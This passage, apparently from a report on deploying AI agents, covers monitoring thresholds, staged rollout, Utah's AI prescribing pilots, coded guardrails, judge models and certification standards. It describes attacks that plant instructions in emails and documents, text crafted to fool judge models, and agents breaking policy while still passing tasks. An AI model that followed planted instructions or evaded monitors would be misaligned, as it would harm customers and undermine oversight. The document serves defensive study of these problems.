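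The deployer sees only a sample of these failures, so it needs an alarm threshold that allows for chance. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random conversations a month and the agent's failure rate is exactly on its 1% target. They will find ten failures on average, but 16 or more in about one month in 20. An alarm set at 16 has an 84% chance of going off in the first month after the failure rate doubles to 2%. If the rate rises to 1.5%, the chance is only 43%, even though the rise means 500 extra failures a month across all conversations. Checking weekly would catch increases sooner but cause more false alarms.

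Some signals need no grading, so they are available sooner. A team can track the average refund, the number of steps per task, or the share of conversations the agent hands to a human. Venugopal recommends watching how often staff override the agent. All of these can change even when the agent hasn't, for example when customers find a new product confusing. To tell the difference, the team can run the agent every night on a fixed set of tasks with known answers. If its results there hold steady while more customers get wrong answers, the customers are probably asking for something new.

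Once the team has confirmed a problem, it can pause the agent, return to the previous version, or keep the agent running with fewer permissions, for example by again requiring a person to approve refunds. The team can go back only if the previous version still exists, and providers withdraw old models. According to Pan and colleagues, some teams run old models alongside new ones because an upgrade can break a working agent. None of these steps recovers money the agent has already sent.

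### Releasing an agent in stages

Monitoring is most useful when the deployer has not yet given the agent much power. In shadow running, the agent receives real requests, but staff handle them as usual and customers never see its answers. The team then compares what the agent would have done with what the staff did. This is safe, but it works best for single decisions. In a long conversation, the customer responds to the staff member, so after the first exchange the team can't know how the customer would have responded to the agent. When the agent and the staff member disagree, the staff member may also be the one who made the mistake.

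The next stage is to give the agent a small share of live work. At 1% of the shop's traffic, it would handle 1,000 conversations a month, so a mistake could affect only a few customers. But a failure that occurs once in 5,000 conversations would have only an 18% chance of appearing in the first month. The conversations should be chosen at random if the results are to apply to other customers. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed start with their own employees. Errors do less harm there and experts are at hand, but employees know the company's products and may ask easier questions than the public.

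The deployer can then extend the agent's authority one kind of task at a time. Each extension needs its own evidence, because a good record on refunds below $50 is weak evidence about refunds of $500, which attract more fraud and involve different products.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026 Utah let an AI system issue new prescriptions in stages. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of a patient's face and answers to a questionnaire, and can prescribe only pre-approved acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

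Published accounts of the stages differ. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes approval by one physician, then daily reviews, then weekly checks of a sample. The table uses the stages from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the patient numbers from Lund's *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026). The last column applies the 3/n rule, counting each patient as one case and treating the 500 as a running total.

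| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Highest serious-error rate not ruled out if they find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two independently approve every prescription in advance | 3% |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| 3 | Later patients | They review at least 10% each month, plus reported problems | Depends on volume |

To advance, Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and obtain the state's written approval, Lund reports. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The agreement test is fairly demanding even with 100 cases, because a system that physicians agreed with only 90% of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing. Nolla says that clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

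Meeting the requirement of no serious adverse events is much weaker evidence of the system's safety in the first stage, because two physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before the patient receives it. A clean record in that stage shows that the system and the physicians are safe together. To assess the system alone, the state needs to count the serious errors that the physicians corrected. The 3% bound applies to the system only if there were no such errors.

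The state also requires that the system miss no "hard stops", which are cases it must refuse or pass to a human, such as patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne. Few of the first 100 patients may fall into these groups. If five do and the system stops all five, it could still be missing as many as 45% of such cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also has outside firms stress-test the safeguards, and these tests can include many more such cases than arise among patients.

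The third stage produces evidence more slowly. If Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians read 100 of them, a month with no errors found rules out only error rates above 3%, and it would take five such months to match the bound from the first 500 patients. An error that nobody notices has a one-in-ten chance of being reviewed. Physicians also examine every reported side effect, but a patient who attributes a rash to the weather won't report it as one.

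The pilot's rule for returning to physician review is better than most companies' informal arrangements because the state set it in advance. After a severe adverse event or critical system failure, Nolla must report it within 24 hours, pause autonomous prescribing, and have physicians review every prescription again. The rule relies on Nolla to report these events itself, although the state says it audits the key figures.

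Utah changed its sample-size rule for an earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original plan, in which physicians would check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system covered 192 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average little more than one per drug. Even if physicians found no errors, almost all the prescriptions they checked could have been for a few common medicines. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can advance, and it has removed two drugs from the list.

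Physicians agreed with 91% of the prescription renewals that Doctronic's system recommended in the first five months of the pilot, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as lab results. The system passed 28% of all cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those handovers unnecessary. The state welcomed the caution, but the agreement rate is hard to interpret without the handover rate, because a system could raise its agreement rate by handing over all but the easiest cases.

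Disagreements can also range from trivial to dangerous. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic scores each one on a published scale of medical risk, and none in its first two monthly reports ranked above "minor-to-moderate". After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

The state's main defence against physicians' objections was the pilot's staged design. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good answer for the first stage, but it doesn't settle how much evidence the state should require before ending that stage.

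### What teams and users do

Few companies publish their monitoring results, so the evidence on practice comes mainly from surveys and usage data. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, concentrating on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% used human checking, 52% used a model as grader and 42% used rules. With so few answers, the true share using human checking could be from about 57% to 86%, even if the respondents were typical. They may not have been, because many probably came from the researchers' professional networks.

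Human checking in the survey includes experts who approve an agent's suggestion before it takes effect and experts who review its work later. Of the agents surveyed, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers. They relied instead on user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons between versions, which makes it harder to tell whether the agent or its work has changed.

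Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at behaviour directly, using records from its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users.

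Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving every action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but people who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise somewhat once they stopped doing so, even if nobody watched more closely. The figures also don't show whether users interrupted the turns that were going wrong. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people regard its growing independence as safe.

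The same study examined 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's business customers. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% (about 8,000) appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data, though they compared some results with internal data. Small classification errors can greatly change a figure as low as 0.8%. If Claude caught 80% of irreversible actions and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others, the true share would be about 0.4%, half the published figure. Some customers may also have reviewed actions later, where Anthropic could not see it.

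People are spending more time with these agents. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. Few people could approve individual actions attentively for that long.

### What monitoring misses

Complaints are a biased count of an agent's failures because customers may not realize they were misinformed. If Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that no bereavement discount existed, he might have paid full price and never complained. Complaints can also arrive late. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed uses an agent to obtain insurers' approval for medical treatment, and the team learns of mistakes only when money is lost or a patient has to wait. A deployer can look for failures that nobody reports by contacting a random sample of customers, or by comparing the agent's promises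 with the company's accounts.

Reviewers who approve by habit are harder to detect because their records look excellent. A physician who approved everything would agree with Nolla's system 100% of the time and help it pass the 95% test. Requiring two independent physicians reduces this danger, and comparing their decisions would show how often careful physicians disagree. Airport security inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A shop could likewise mix 50 invented failures into the month's traces. If the reviewers catch 40, they are probably missing about a fifth of real failures too, provided the invented ones are equally hard to spot.

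Monitoring also creates a new store of sensitive information. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data, and detailed traces would copy that data into another system that thieves could target. Removing personal details from traces reduces this risk but can also hide privacy breaches. If an agent gives one customer another customer's address, a trace with both addresses blanked out looks normal. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company sends the state redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases every month. State officials can judge the medical reasoning from these excerpts but would struggle to find a privacy breach. Insurers may want access as well. Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues recommend that insurers work with model providers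 to monitor policyholders' controls.

Even a good grader leaves many conversations for people to check. The grader in the earlier example would flag 3,000 of 100,000 conversations a month. Checking them at two minutes each would take 100 hours, two-thirds of it spent on conversations where nothing went wrong. If each of the roughly 1,280 real failures costs the shop $30, the shop loses about $38,000 a month, which easily justifies the checking. A shop with 2,000 conversations a month would lose less than $800, and building and testing a grader would probably cost more than the failures.

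## Guardrails written as code

A guardrail runs after the model proposes a tool call and before the tool acts, so it can stop a wrong refund before the money is sent. A reviewer who finds the refund in last month's traces can't get the money back. If the guardrail is ordinary program code, it returns the same result for the same facts, however the customer words the request. The hard part is turning a policy written for people into conditions that a program can test.

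### Turning a policy into a rule

A shop might allow one refund per order, within 30 days, and require a manager's approval for refunds above $200. An experienced clerk could apply this policy easily, but a programmer has to ask some questions first. Do the 30 days run from purchase or from delivery? Does a refund that failed halfway count as the one refund? Does the $200 limit apply to each payment or to everything a customer gets back? Does a manager approve by saying so in the chat, or by making an entry that only managers can make?

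Suppose the shop counts from delivery, counts refunds in progress, applies the limit to each payment and keeps approvals in its own system. Each part of the policy then becomes a trigger, a condition and an action:

| Trigger | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent calls the refund tool | The order arrived more than 30 days ago, or has no delivery date | Refuse |
| Agent calls the refund tool | The order already has a refund, completed or in progress | Refuse |
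| Agent calls the refund tool | The amount is above $200 and no unused manager's approval matches this order and amount | Hold for a manager |

If none of the conditions is true, the refund goes ahead. For example, the agent proposes to refund $80 on an order that arrived 12 days ago. The program looks up the order, finds no earlier refund and an amount below $200, and lets the tool run. In the trace shown earlier, the agent refunded $80 on an order that had arrived 41 days before. The program would have blocked that refund because the first condition was true. It would have sent the agent the reason instead, so the agent could explain it to the customer.

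The program has to read the delivery date from the order database. If it took the date from the model's tool call, it would only be checking that the model had written an acceptable one. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) applies this principle to agents that manage cloud computers. Its prototype treats the model's output as a proposal and compares it with the true state of the system. The prototype stopped every unsafe proposal in the paper's test.

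"Once per order" is hard to enforce because, if the payment service doesn't respond, the agent can't tell whether the money went out and may try again. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) solve this by recording a reservation before the tool runs and keeping it while the outcome is unknown. Their system also ties each customer confirmation to one exact action and accepts it only once. If the shop treated managers' approvals the same way, approval for a $250 refund would not authorise a $400 refund or a second payment of $250.

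### Checks that read language

The simplest guardrails are text filters, which search the customer's message or the agent's reply for patterns or run a small classifier on it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists several, including Presidio, which finds and removes personal details, and LlamaFirewall, which combines several detectors for attacks and insecure code. A fixed pattern reliably finds whatever matches it, such as a 16-digit card number. But a filter can't enforce the refund policy, because a customer may send the same message, "please refund my $80", on day 12 or day 41.

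A second language model can act as a judge. It works like the model graders used in monitoring, except that it scores an action before the agent takes it, and the guardrail blocks the action if the score is above a threshold. The judge can assess whether goods arrived damaged, for example, but its assessment is not guaranteed to be correct in any particular case.

A judge's error rate can be high. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested 23 judges on 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attackers' goals, all short instructions from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in the emails and documents that an agent reads. Given one of each at random, the weakest judge rated the attacker's goal as riskier 66% of the time, and the best judge did so 86% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. The judges saw only the instruction, so they might do better with the surrounding conversation.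 In a second experiment, text written to mislead the judges raised the share of attacks they missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested.

### Checks on a single action

Rule languages let a company write conditions on the tool call itself. In AgentSpec, a language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun present in *AgentSpec* (2025), the shop's third rule might look like this:

```
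rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
  amount_above_200
  !manager_approved
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and each condition stands for a short program that returns true or false. The rule applies only when all its conditions are true, so the shop's policy needs three separate rules. The last part can stop the agent, ask a person (as here), run a different action, or tell the model to reconsider. AgentSpec guarantees that a rule takes effect whenever its trigger occurs and its conditions are true, but an action that no rule covers goes ahead.

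*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite default and blocks every call that no rule allows. A language model writes a list of permissions for each task, based on the user's request. If the user asks for a summary on the messaging service Slack, for example, the list might allow reading emails and posting to Slack but not sending email. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the list. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new list would allow any call that the old one blocked. If it would, the change needs approval. Otherwise the change takes effect at once. In one test, only 6% of changes needed approval.

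Progent therefore guarantees that an agent's permissions never grow without approval, even if a planted instruction deceives the model that writes the list. This helps against attackers, but it doesn't establish that the list follows company policy. A list that allows refunds on the customer's own orders would still allow a refund on day 41 unless the shop adds its own fixed rule. Progent supports such rules, and the task's list can't override them.

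Cloud providers now sell similar checks. Toyoda and colleagues report that Microsoft's Foundry service applies guardrails when an agent calls a tool and when the tool responds, and that its Agent 365 routes registered tools through a gateway that enforces policy at each call. Companies write policies for such engines in general-purpose languages like Rego, Cedar and CEL. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write that Amazon's Cedar has a formally verified procedure for evaluating its rules, and that these engines mostly decide based on who is asking and the properties of what they ask for. The 30-day and $200 conditions fit that form well, but to enforce "once per order", the shop would have to count the refunds itself and pass the number to the engine.

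### Checks on history and origin

Palumbo and colleagues built a system, FORGE, that keeps the history itself. It maintains a graph of every message, tool call and result, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. Its rules are in Datalog, a language designed for querying databases. A simplified version of the once-per-order rule would be:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a, order), RefundIssued(order).
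```

This means "deny action *a* if it is a refund on an order that already has one". The graph is most useful for rules about where information came from. For example, a company may want to forbid an email to an outsider if the text could depend on both a confidential file and a document from a stranger. FORGE checks this by following the arrows back from the email. It adds an arrow whenever one event might have influenced another, so it sometimes blocks an email that the confidential file didn't affect.

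LeanGuard, the system by Sankar and colleagues, also uses history, and comes with a proof that it applies its rules correctly. Its rules are in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. It allows a call only if four things are true:

- at least one rule permits this kind of action
- every requirement that applies is met
- no prohibition applies
- none of the checks produced an error

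In the refund example, one rule would permit refunds to a logged-in customer, and the three parts of the policy would be requirements. An order with no delivery date would produce an error, so LeanGuard would refuse the refund. The proof shows that, for every possible policy and history, any call the program allows satisfies the policy's formal meaning. The computer checks the proof once, when a developer installs the policy, so the check doesn't slow down refunds.

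All these systems decide about the next action. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes one that forecasts where the agent is heading. It groups an agent's situations into a small number of states, learns how often each state leads to each other, and calculates the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe one. Suppose a refund agent that has found the right order finishes properly 95% of the time and loses track of the order 5% of the time. Once lost, it recovers with probability 60%, remains lost for another step with probability 30%, and issues a wrong refund with probability 10%. If *v* is the chance of an eventual wrong refund when the agent has the right order and *u* is the chance when it is lost, then:

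v = 0.05u

u = 0.6v + 0.3u + 0.1

The solution is about 0.7% for *v* and 15% for *u*. A guardrail with a 10% threshold would let the first agent continue but transfer the second agent's customer to a person before the agent proposed any refund. This could help where no rule identifies the wrong action in advance. But the result is a forecast, and a new model may move between states at different rates. In *ProbGuard*'s experiments with robots and driverless cars, safety improved without a loss of task performance.

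### Safety, completed tasks and delay

Most of these results come from the systems' developers. τ²-bench is a successor to the τ-bench customer-service test, and DTap is a collection of attacks on agents in several industries. ToolSafe is a guardrail that uses a judge model.

| Guardrail | Test | Unsafe outcomes, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge model | AgentDojo | 4.7% → 0.4% | 25.4% → 18.0% |
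| ToolSafe | τ²-bench | 2.0% → 1.6% | 72.7% → 71.6% |
| AgentSpec | Robot arm, ten kinds of hazard | Up to 79% → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | τ²-bench | 2.0% → 2.6% | 72.7% → 66.9% |
| FORGE | AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| LeanGuard | τ²-bench | 2.0% → 0% | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| LeanGuard, read-only | DTap | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |

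The rows are not a ranking, because the researchers used different agents, attacks and basic precautions. On AgentDojo alone, the attack success rate without any of these guardrails ranges from 4.7% to 39.9%. Some comparisons also favour the guardrail built by the researchers who ran them. Sankar and colleagues ran the τ²-bench tests of ToolSafe and Progent and counted violations with LeanGuard's own rules, so LeanGuard was certain to have zero violations. The small changes in violations for ToolSafe and Progent could be due to chance. Progent was also at a disadvantage because it is mainly meant to stop planted instructions, which these customer-service tasks don't contain.

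AgentSpec's result has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules after reading descriptions of the hazards in the test. They therefore showed that the language can express such rules, but a company has to identify the hazards itself.

The choice of rule affects the number of completed tasks far more than the choice of system. With FORGE, the agent completed 62.5% of AgentDojo tasks under a policy that checks where each recipient or payment target came from. When Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to enforce a stricter policy, which forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, completion fell to 33.2%. LeanGuard's 12.5% completion rate on DTap likewise reflects a policy that let agents read records but not change them. In telecoms, where the legitimate tasks rarely required a change, completion stayed at 75% while successful attacks fell from 55%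 to 2%.

Guardrails can also help agents complete more tasks. Palumbo and colleagues turned τ²-bench's airline and retail policies into FORGE rules and ran three models on 164 tasks, four times each. The retail rules require the customer's confirmation, lock an order after a return or exchange, and allow refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. With the rules, completion rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. The chance of succeeding on all four tries at an airline task rose from 58% to 67%. This is probably because the agent can learn from a refusal what it got wrong. FORGE refused at least one call in 131 of the 1,368 retail runs, and the agent still completed the task in 108 of them.

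The gains were uneven. GPT-5.2 improved from 63% to 77.5% on the airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81%. In Sankar and colleagues' test of smaller models, LeanGuard had little effect overall but reduced the completion rate on retail tasks from 73.9% to 66.0%.

Checking a coded rule takes milliseconds, while a call to a judge model takes seconds. FORGE typically needed 0.7 milliseconds per decision with 32 agents running at once, and He and Yu's prototype added about 12 milliseconds. AgentSpec's delay was also in milliseconds. Most of the delay with coded rules comes from what the agent does after a refusal. In one FORGE test, where agents repeatedly tried to send a forbidden email, the average run took 7.6 to 11.1 seconds instead of 5.3.

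### Which policies a check can enforce

An ideal guardrail of this kind would block every forbidden sequence of actions and never interfere with a permitted one. Ray proves that this is possible only if two conditions hold. First, every breach must occur at a definite moment, after which nothing the agent does can put it right. Second, the guardrail must have the facts and the memory to recognise that moment before it arrives.

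Computer scientists call a policy that meets the first condition a safety property. Formally, every forbidden sequence has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. All three parts of the refund policy are safety properties. For example, a second refund on an order breaks the policy as soon as it happens, and the guardrail needs only a counter for each order to detect the violation beforehand.

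A guardrail that must allow or refuse each action immediately can't enforce the policy "Every refund must be followed by a confirmation email." An agent that has just issued a refund hasn't broken the policy yet, because it might still send the email. If the guardrail refuses the refund, it may block an agent that would have complied. If it allows the refund and the email never comes, it can't recall the money. A system that could hold the payment until the email was ready could enforce the policy. Without such a system, the shop can adopt a slightly different policy that is enforceable, forbidding any new refund until the agent has sent the confirmation email for the last one.

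Ray also shows why rule languages should be limited. A set of rules that can never block anything usually contains a mistake, so a company would want software to check for this. No program can make this check for every set of rules if the language has two counters that can go down as well as up. If counters can only rise and the conditions on them are simple, a program can always do it, though it may take a long time. Counts of refunds per order and totals of money sent per day fit this restricted form.

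### The price in refused legitimate actions

These results assume that the guardrail has the correct facts, but often it doesn't. If the shop waives the 30-day limit for goods that arrived damaged, a model has to judge the customer's description, and it will sometimes be wrong. A stricter threshold lets fewer false claims through but refuses more honest ones. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show that each body of evidence has a best possible trade-off between these errors. New evidence, such as a photograph of the damage, can improve on that trade-off, but adding judges or software that use the same evidence can't.

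Ray gives the example of a judge that misses 5% of violations and wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate actions. If 200 of 1,000 late claims a month are false, this judge would pay ten of them and refuse 80 honest customers. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what each error costs. If a wrong refund costs $80 and refusing an honest customer costs $20 in staff time and goodwill, the shop should refuse a claim when its probability *p* of being false satisfies:

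80p > 20(1 − p)

The guardrail should refuse any claim with more than a 20% chance of being false. If a refusal only sends the case to a person who can decide in two minutes, it does less harm and the threshold should be lower.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent attempts ten forbidden actions and a judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through. To keep that chance below 5%, the judge could miss only about 0.5% of violations.

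Demonstrating such a low rate takes many examples. Ray set the judges' thresholds with a method that guarantees an average miss rate, using half of the 35 attacker goals at a time. When he asked for at most 5% misses, every judge had to block everything, partly because the method needs at least 19 examples to support a 5% guarantee and half of 35 is only 17 or 18. When he asked for at most 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of the attacker goals but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. A shop that wants a usable judge therefore has to collect many more examples of bad claims than Ray used.

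A refusal also changes what the agent does next. One agent may give up after a refusal and another may try something worse, even if both behaved identically before the shop installed the guardrail. Ray proves that the shop can't tell the two apart from old traces and judges' scores, so it has to run the agent with the guardrail in place. He compared 389 pairs of runs, one with and one without a judge that stopped 12% of calls. In 29 pairs the attack succeeded only without the judge, and in 22 only with it.

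Rules with no judge refuse legitimate actions too. When Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent, the rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers inspected them and found 58 (17%) harmless. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench, including 164 only because two of its rules were stricter than the written policy and another 72 because it mishandled the precision of prices.

### Whether the rule is right

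LeanGuard's proof holds despite its strict rules and its fault with prices, because the proof shows only that the program applies the rules as written to the facts it receives. It doesn't show that the rules match the company's policy or that the facts are true. If the shop's programmer had counted 30 days from purchase, the proof would still be valid, but customers with slow deliveries would lose their refunds. The proof also doesn't cover actions that take another route, since a check can only stop actions that pass through it.

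Sankar and colleagues had a language model read the τ²-bench runs and flag any that broke the benchmark's written policy. The model flagged 9.7% of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5% of runs with it, even though LeanGuard's rules had approved every call in the latter. In some of these cases, the model lacked facts that LeanGuard had. In others, the coded rules were incomplete. For instance, they omitted the written policy's limit on a customer's total data top-ups. Some confirmations were also wrong because the software that recorded consent had misread the conversation.

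FORGE's rules had a similar omission. The benchmark's policies allow agents only one tool call at a time, but no rule enforced this. With FORGE running, agents still made more than one call at a time in 34% of the airline turns in which they used tools.

Language models can help write the rules, but they also leave things out. Wang and colleagues asked o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write rules for the robot arm. About 96% of what its rules flagged was hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards. Newer models probably do better, but someone still has to check their work. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the written policy has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy. The first check would have caught FORGE's missing rule, and the second would have caught LeanGuard's strict ones.

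Completing the task is weak evidence that the agent followed the rules. In 17 retail runs without FORGE, agents looked up products before checking the customer's identity, which the policy forbids. The benchmark gave full marks to 13 of these runs because the order database ended up in the right state.

A correct rule about tool calls also doesn't cover what the agent tells customers. The attack still succeeded in 289 of the DTap runs with LeanGuard, but LeanGuard didn't allow a call that changed anything in any of them. The harm came from the agent's reply, such as a false statement of company policy, which is also what caused Jake Moffatt's loss. Preventing this kind of harm requires a filter, a judge or a person to check the reply.

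### Keeping the rules up to date

A shop that cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 on 1 November has to decide what happens to orders from October. If customers bought under the old terms, the rule should apply the refund period in force on the order date. The shop therefore needs to keep old versions of its rules and record both the rule version and the agent version in each trace. Every rule version also needs tests on both sides of each limit, for example refunds on days 30 and 31, and refunds of $200 and $200.01.

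Old traces provide a larger test. The shop can run the new rule on last year's refunds, count the ones it would have refused, and have staff read a sample. This works only if the shop stored the facts behind each decision, because the order database will have changed since. Sankar and colleagues stored these facts for LeanGuard and reproduced all 7,720 of its decisions in a later replay. A design by He and Yu also links each record to the previous one with a cryptographic fingerprint, so that an auditor can detect later alterations. The next step, as with a new agent, is to try the rule on a small share of live traffic.

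Refusals also show what to fix. Of LeanGuard's 1,613 refusals under its policy rules on τ²-bench, only 153 were for actions that the policy ruled out altogether. In 534 cases the agent tried to use a tool it didn't have, usually one on the customer's own phone. In 298 it had skipped an earlier step, such as verifying the customer, and in 191 it tried to repeat something already done. Clearer instructions to the agent would probably prevent many of these. Telling agents which rule they had broken also cut blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of refused actions that they went on to complete properly from 5.5% to 9.1%.

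Some mistakes are so regular that a program could correct them. Sankar and colleagues used Lean to search for small corrections that would make refused calls acceptable, and found one in 88 of the 252 cases where the agent had supplied a wrong value. In 64 of those 88, the correction was to send the refund to the original payment method. The search typically took two milliseconds, but the researchers ran it afterwards, so no agent has yet used the corrections.

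Managers' decisions can help show whether the $200 limit is set at the right level. Suppose 1,200 refunds a month are between $200 and $300, and managers take two minutes over each and refuse six. The shop uses 40 hours of managers' time to save about $1,500, so it might reasonably raise the limit to $300. Before changing the rule, it should have someone else review a random sample of the approvals, in case the managers approve by habit.

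## Standards and certificates for AI agents

The shop can test its own refund rules, but a bank considering the same agent or an insurer can't see them. If an auditor checks the agent or the company behind it against a published standard, many outsiders can use the result. A company that meets the requirements may receive a certificate. Before relying on one, a buyer needs to know what the auditor examined, because some standards cover how an organisation manages AI and others cover how a particular agent behaves.

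### Managing AI and testing an agent

The best-known standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets out a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. An auditor would ask whether the shop has assessed the risks of its refund agent, put somebody in charge of them and checked that its precautions work, but wouldn't have to test the agent with a refund request.

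The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers similar topics in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which is voluntary guidance on governing AI and identifying, measuring and managing its risks. A company can follow the framework but can't get a certificate for doing so, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

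The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs STAR for AI, a public register of companies' AI controls. A company can join by completing a self-assessment questionnaire, and a higher level adds outside assurance that builds on ISO/IEC 42001. The alliance writes separate guidance for the different types of firms involved in an AI service. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) is for auditors of companies that use other firms' AI, which includes most deployers.

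AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025, applies to a named agent. Auditors check the controls around the agent, and AIUC tests how the agent responds to difficult requests.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | International standards bodies | US government agency | Industry association | Company that also sells insurance |
| Object | An organisation's management of AI | An organisation's handling of AI risks | A company's controls over its AI | One agent and the controls around it |
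| Revision | Review at least every five years | Formal review due by 2028 | No fixed cycle | Quarterly |
| Tests of the agent | No set test | Suggested | No set test | By outsiders, at least every three months |
| Certificate | Yes | No | Self-assessment or outside assurance | Yes, for 12 months |

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial authorities) in July 2026, argues that certificates for a provider's governance don't show that a particular agent is properly configured where it is used. AIUC sells the alternative and acknowledges its commercial interest, but the argument is sound, because a model provider with an excellent management system still doesn't control whether a shop lets its agent refund $50 or $50,000.

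A certificate for the shop's refund agent doesn't cover the pricing agent that the shop will build next spring, but a good management system should ensure that the new agent is reviewed before it goes live. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to look for certificates for both the agent and the management system.

### One risk under four standards

The differences are clearest for a single risk, such as an agent inventing an answer. AIUC-1 has three requirements for this risk. D001 requires safeguards against invented answers, for example fact-checking, citations, or flags on low-confidence answers. D002 requires an outside expert to test for invented answers at least every three months. E003 requires a plan for invented answers that cost customers substantial sums, covering who is responsible, how to limit the damage and what to tell customers.

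NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI singles out the risk, which it calls "confabulation", though the main framework doesn't. The document suggests voluntary actions, such as verifying the sources that a system cites, both before and after release.

The Cloud Security Alliance says its controls for AI customers are meant to reduce security, privacy and compliance risks. A wrong statement about a refund doesn't clearly fall under any of these, so an auditor would have to assess it under a general control, such as one on validating outputs. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention invented answers. A company that identifies them as a risk has to address them, but it can decide how.

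The Air Canada case helps test how much the extra detail in AIUC-1 achieves. The chatbot's wrong answer linked to a page that contradicted it, so it would have satisfied a simple rule that factual claims need citations. Only a check that the cited page supports the claim would have caught the error, and AIUC lists "groundedness safeguards" of this sort among its evidence for D001. The outside test would have helped only if the testers had asked about claiming the fare after travel.

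Flagging low-confidence answers may help even less, because most agents judged their own work poorly in Rabanser and colleagues' airline tests. A company could show an auditor that it has such a flag without being any safer.

### What AIUC-1 contains

The release of 15 July 2026, which AIUC attached to its response, has 51 active requirements: eight on data and privacy, ten on security, twelve on safety, four on reliability, fifteen on accountability and two on harm to society. ElevenLabs, a certified voice AI company, gives the same total. The requirements are broken down into about 180 practices, roughly 120 that a company "should" follow and 65 that it "may". AIUC also keeps a separate list of evidence items, so published counts of its "controls" depend on which of these the writer counted.

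Only six of AIUC-1's 51 requirements call for outsiders to test the agent. These tests cover attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, risks the company has defined for itself, invented answers and tool calls. Most of the other requirements call for a policy, a record or a technical safeguard. For the two requirements on harm to society, which concern cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, the main evidence is the model provider's own test results.

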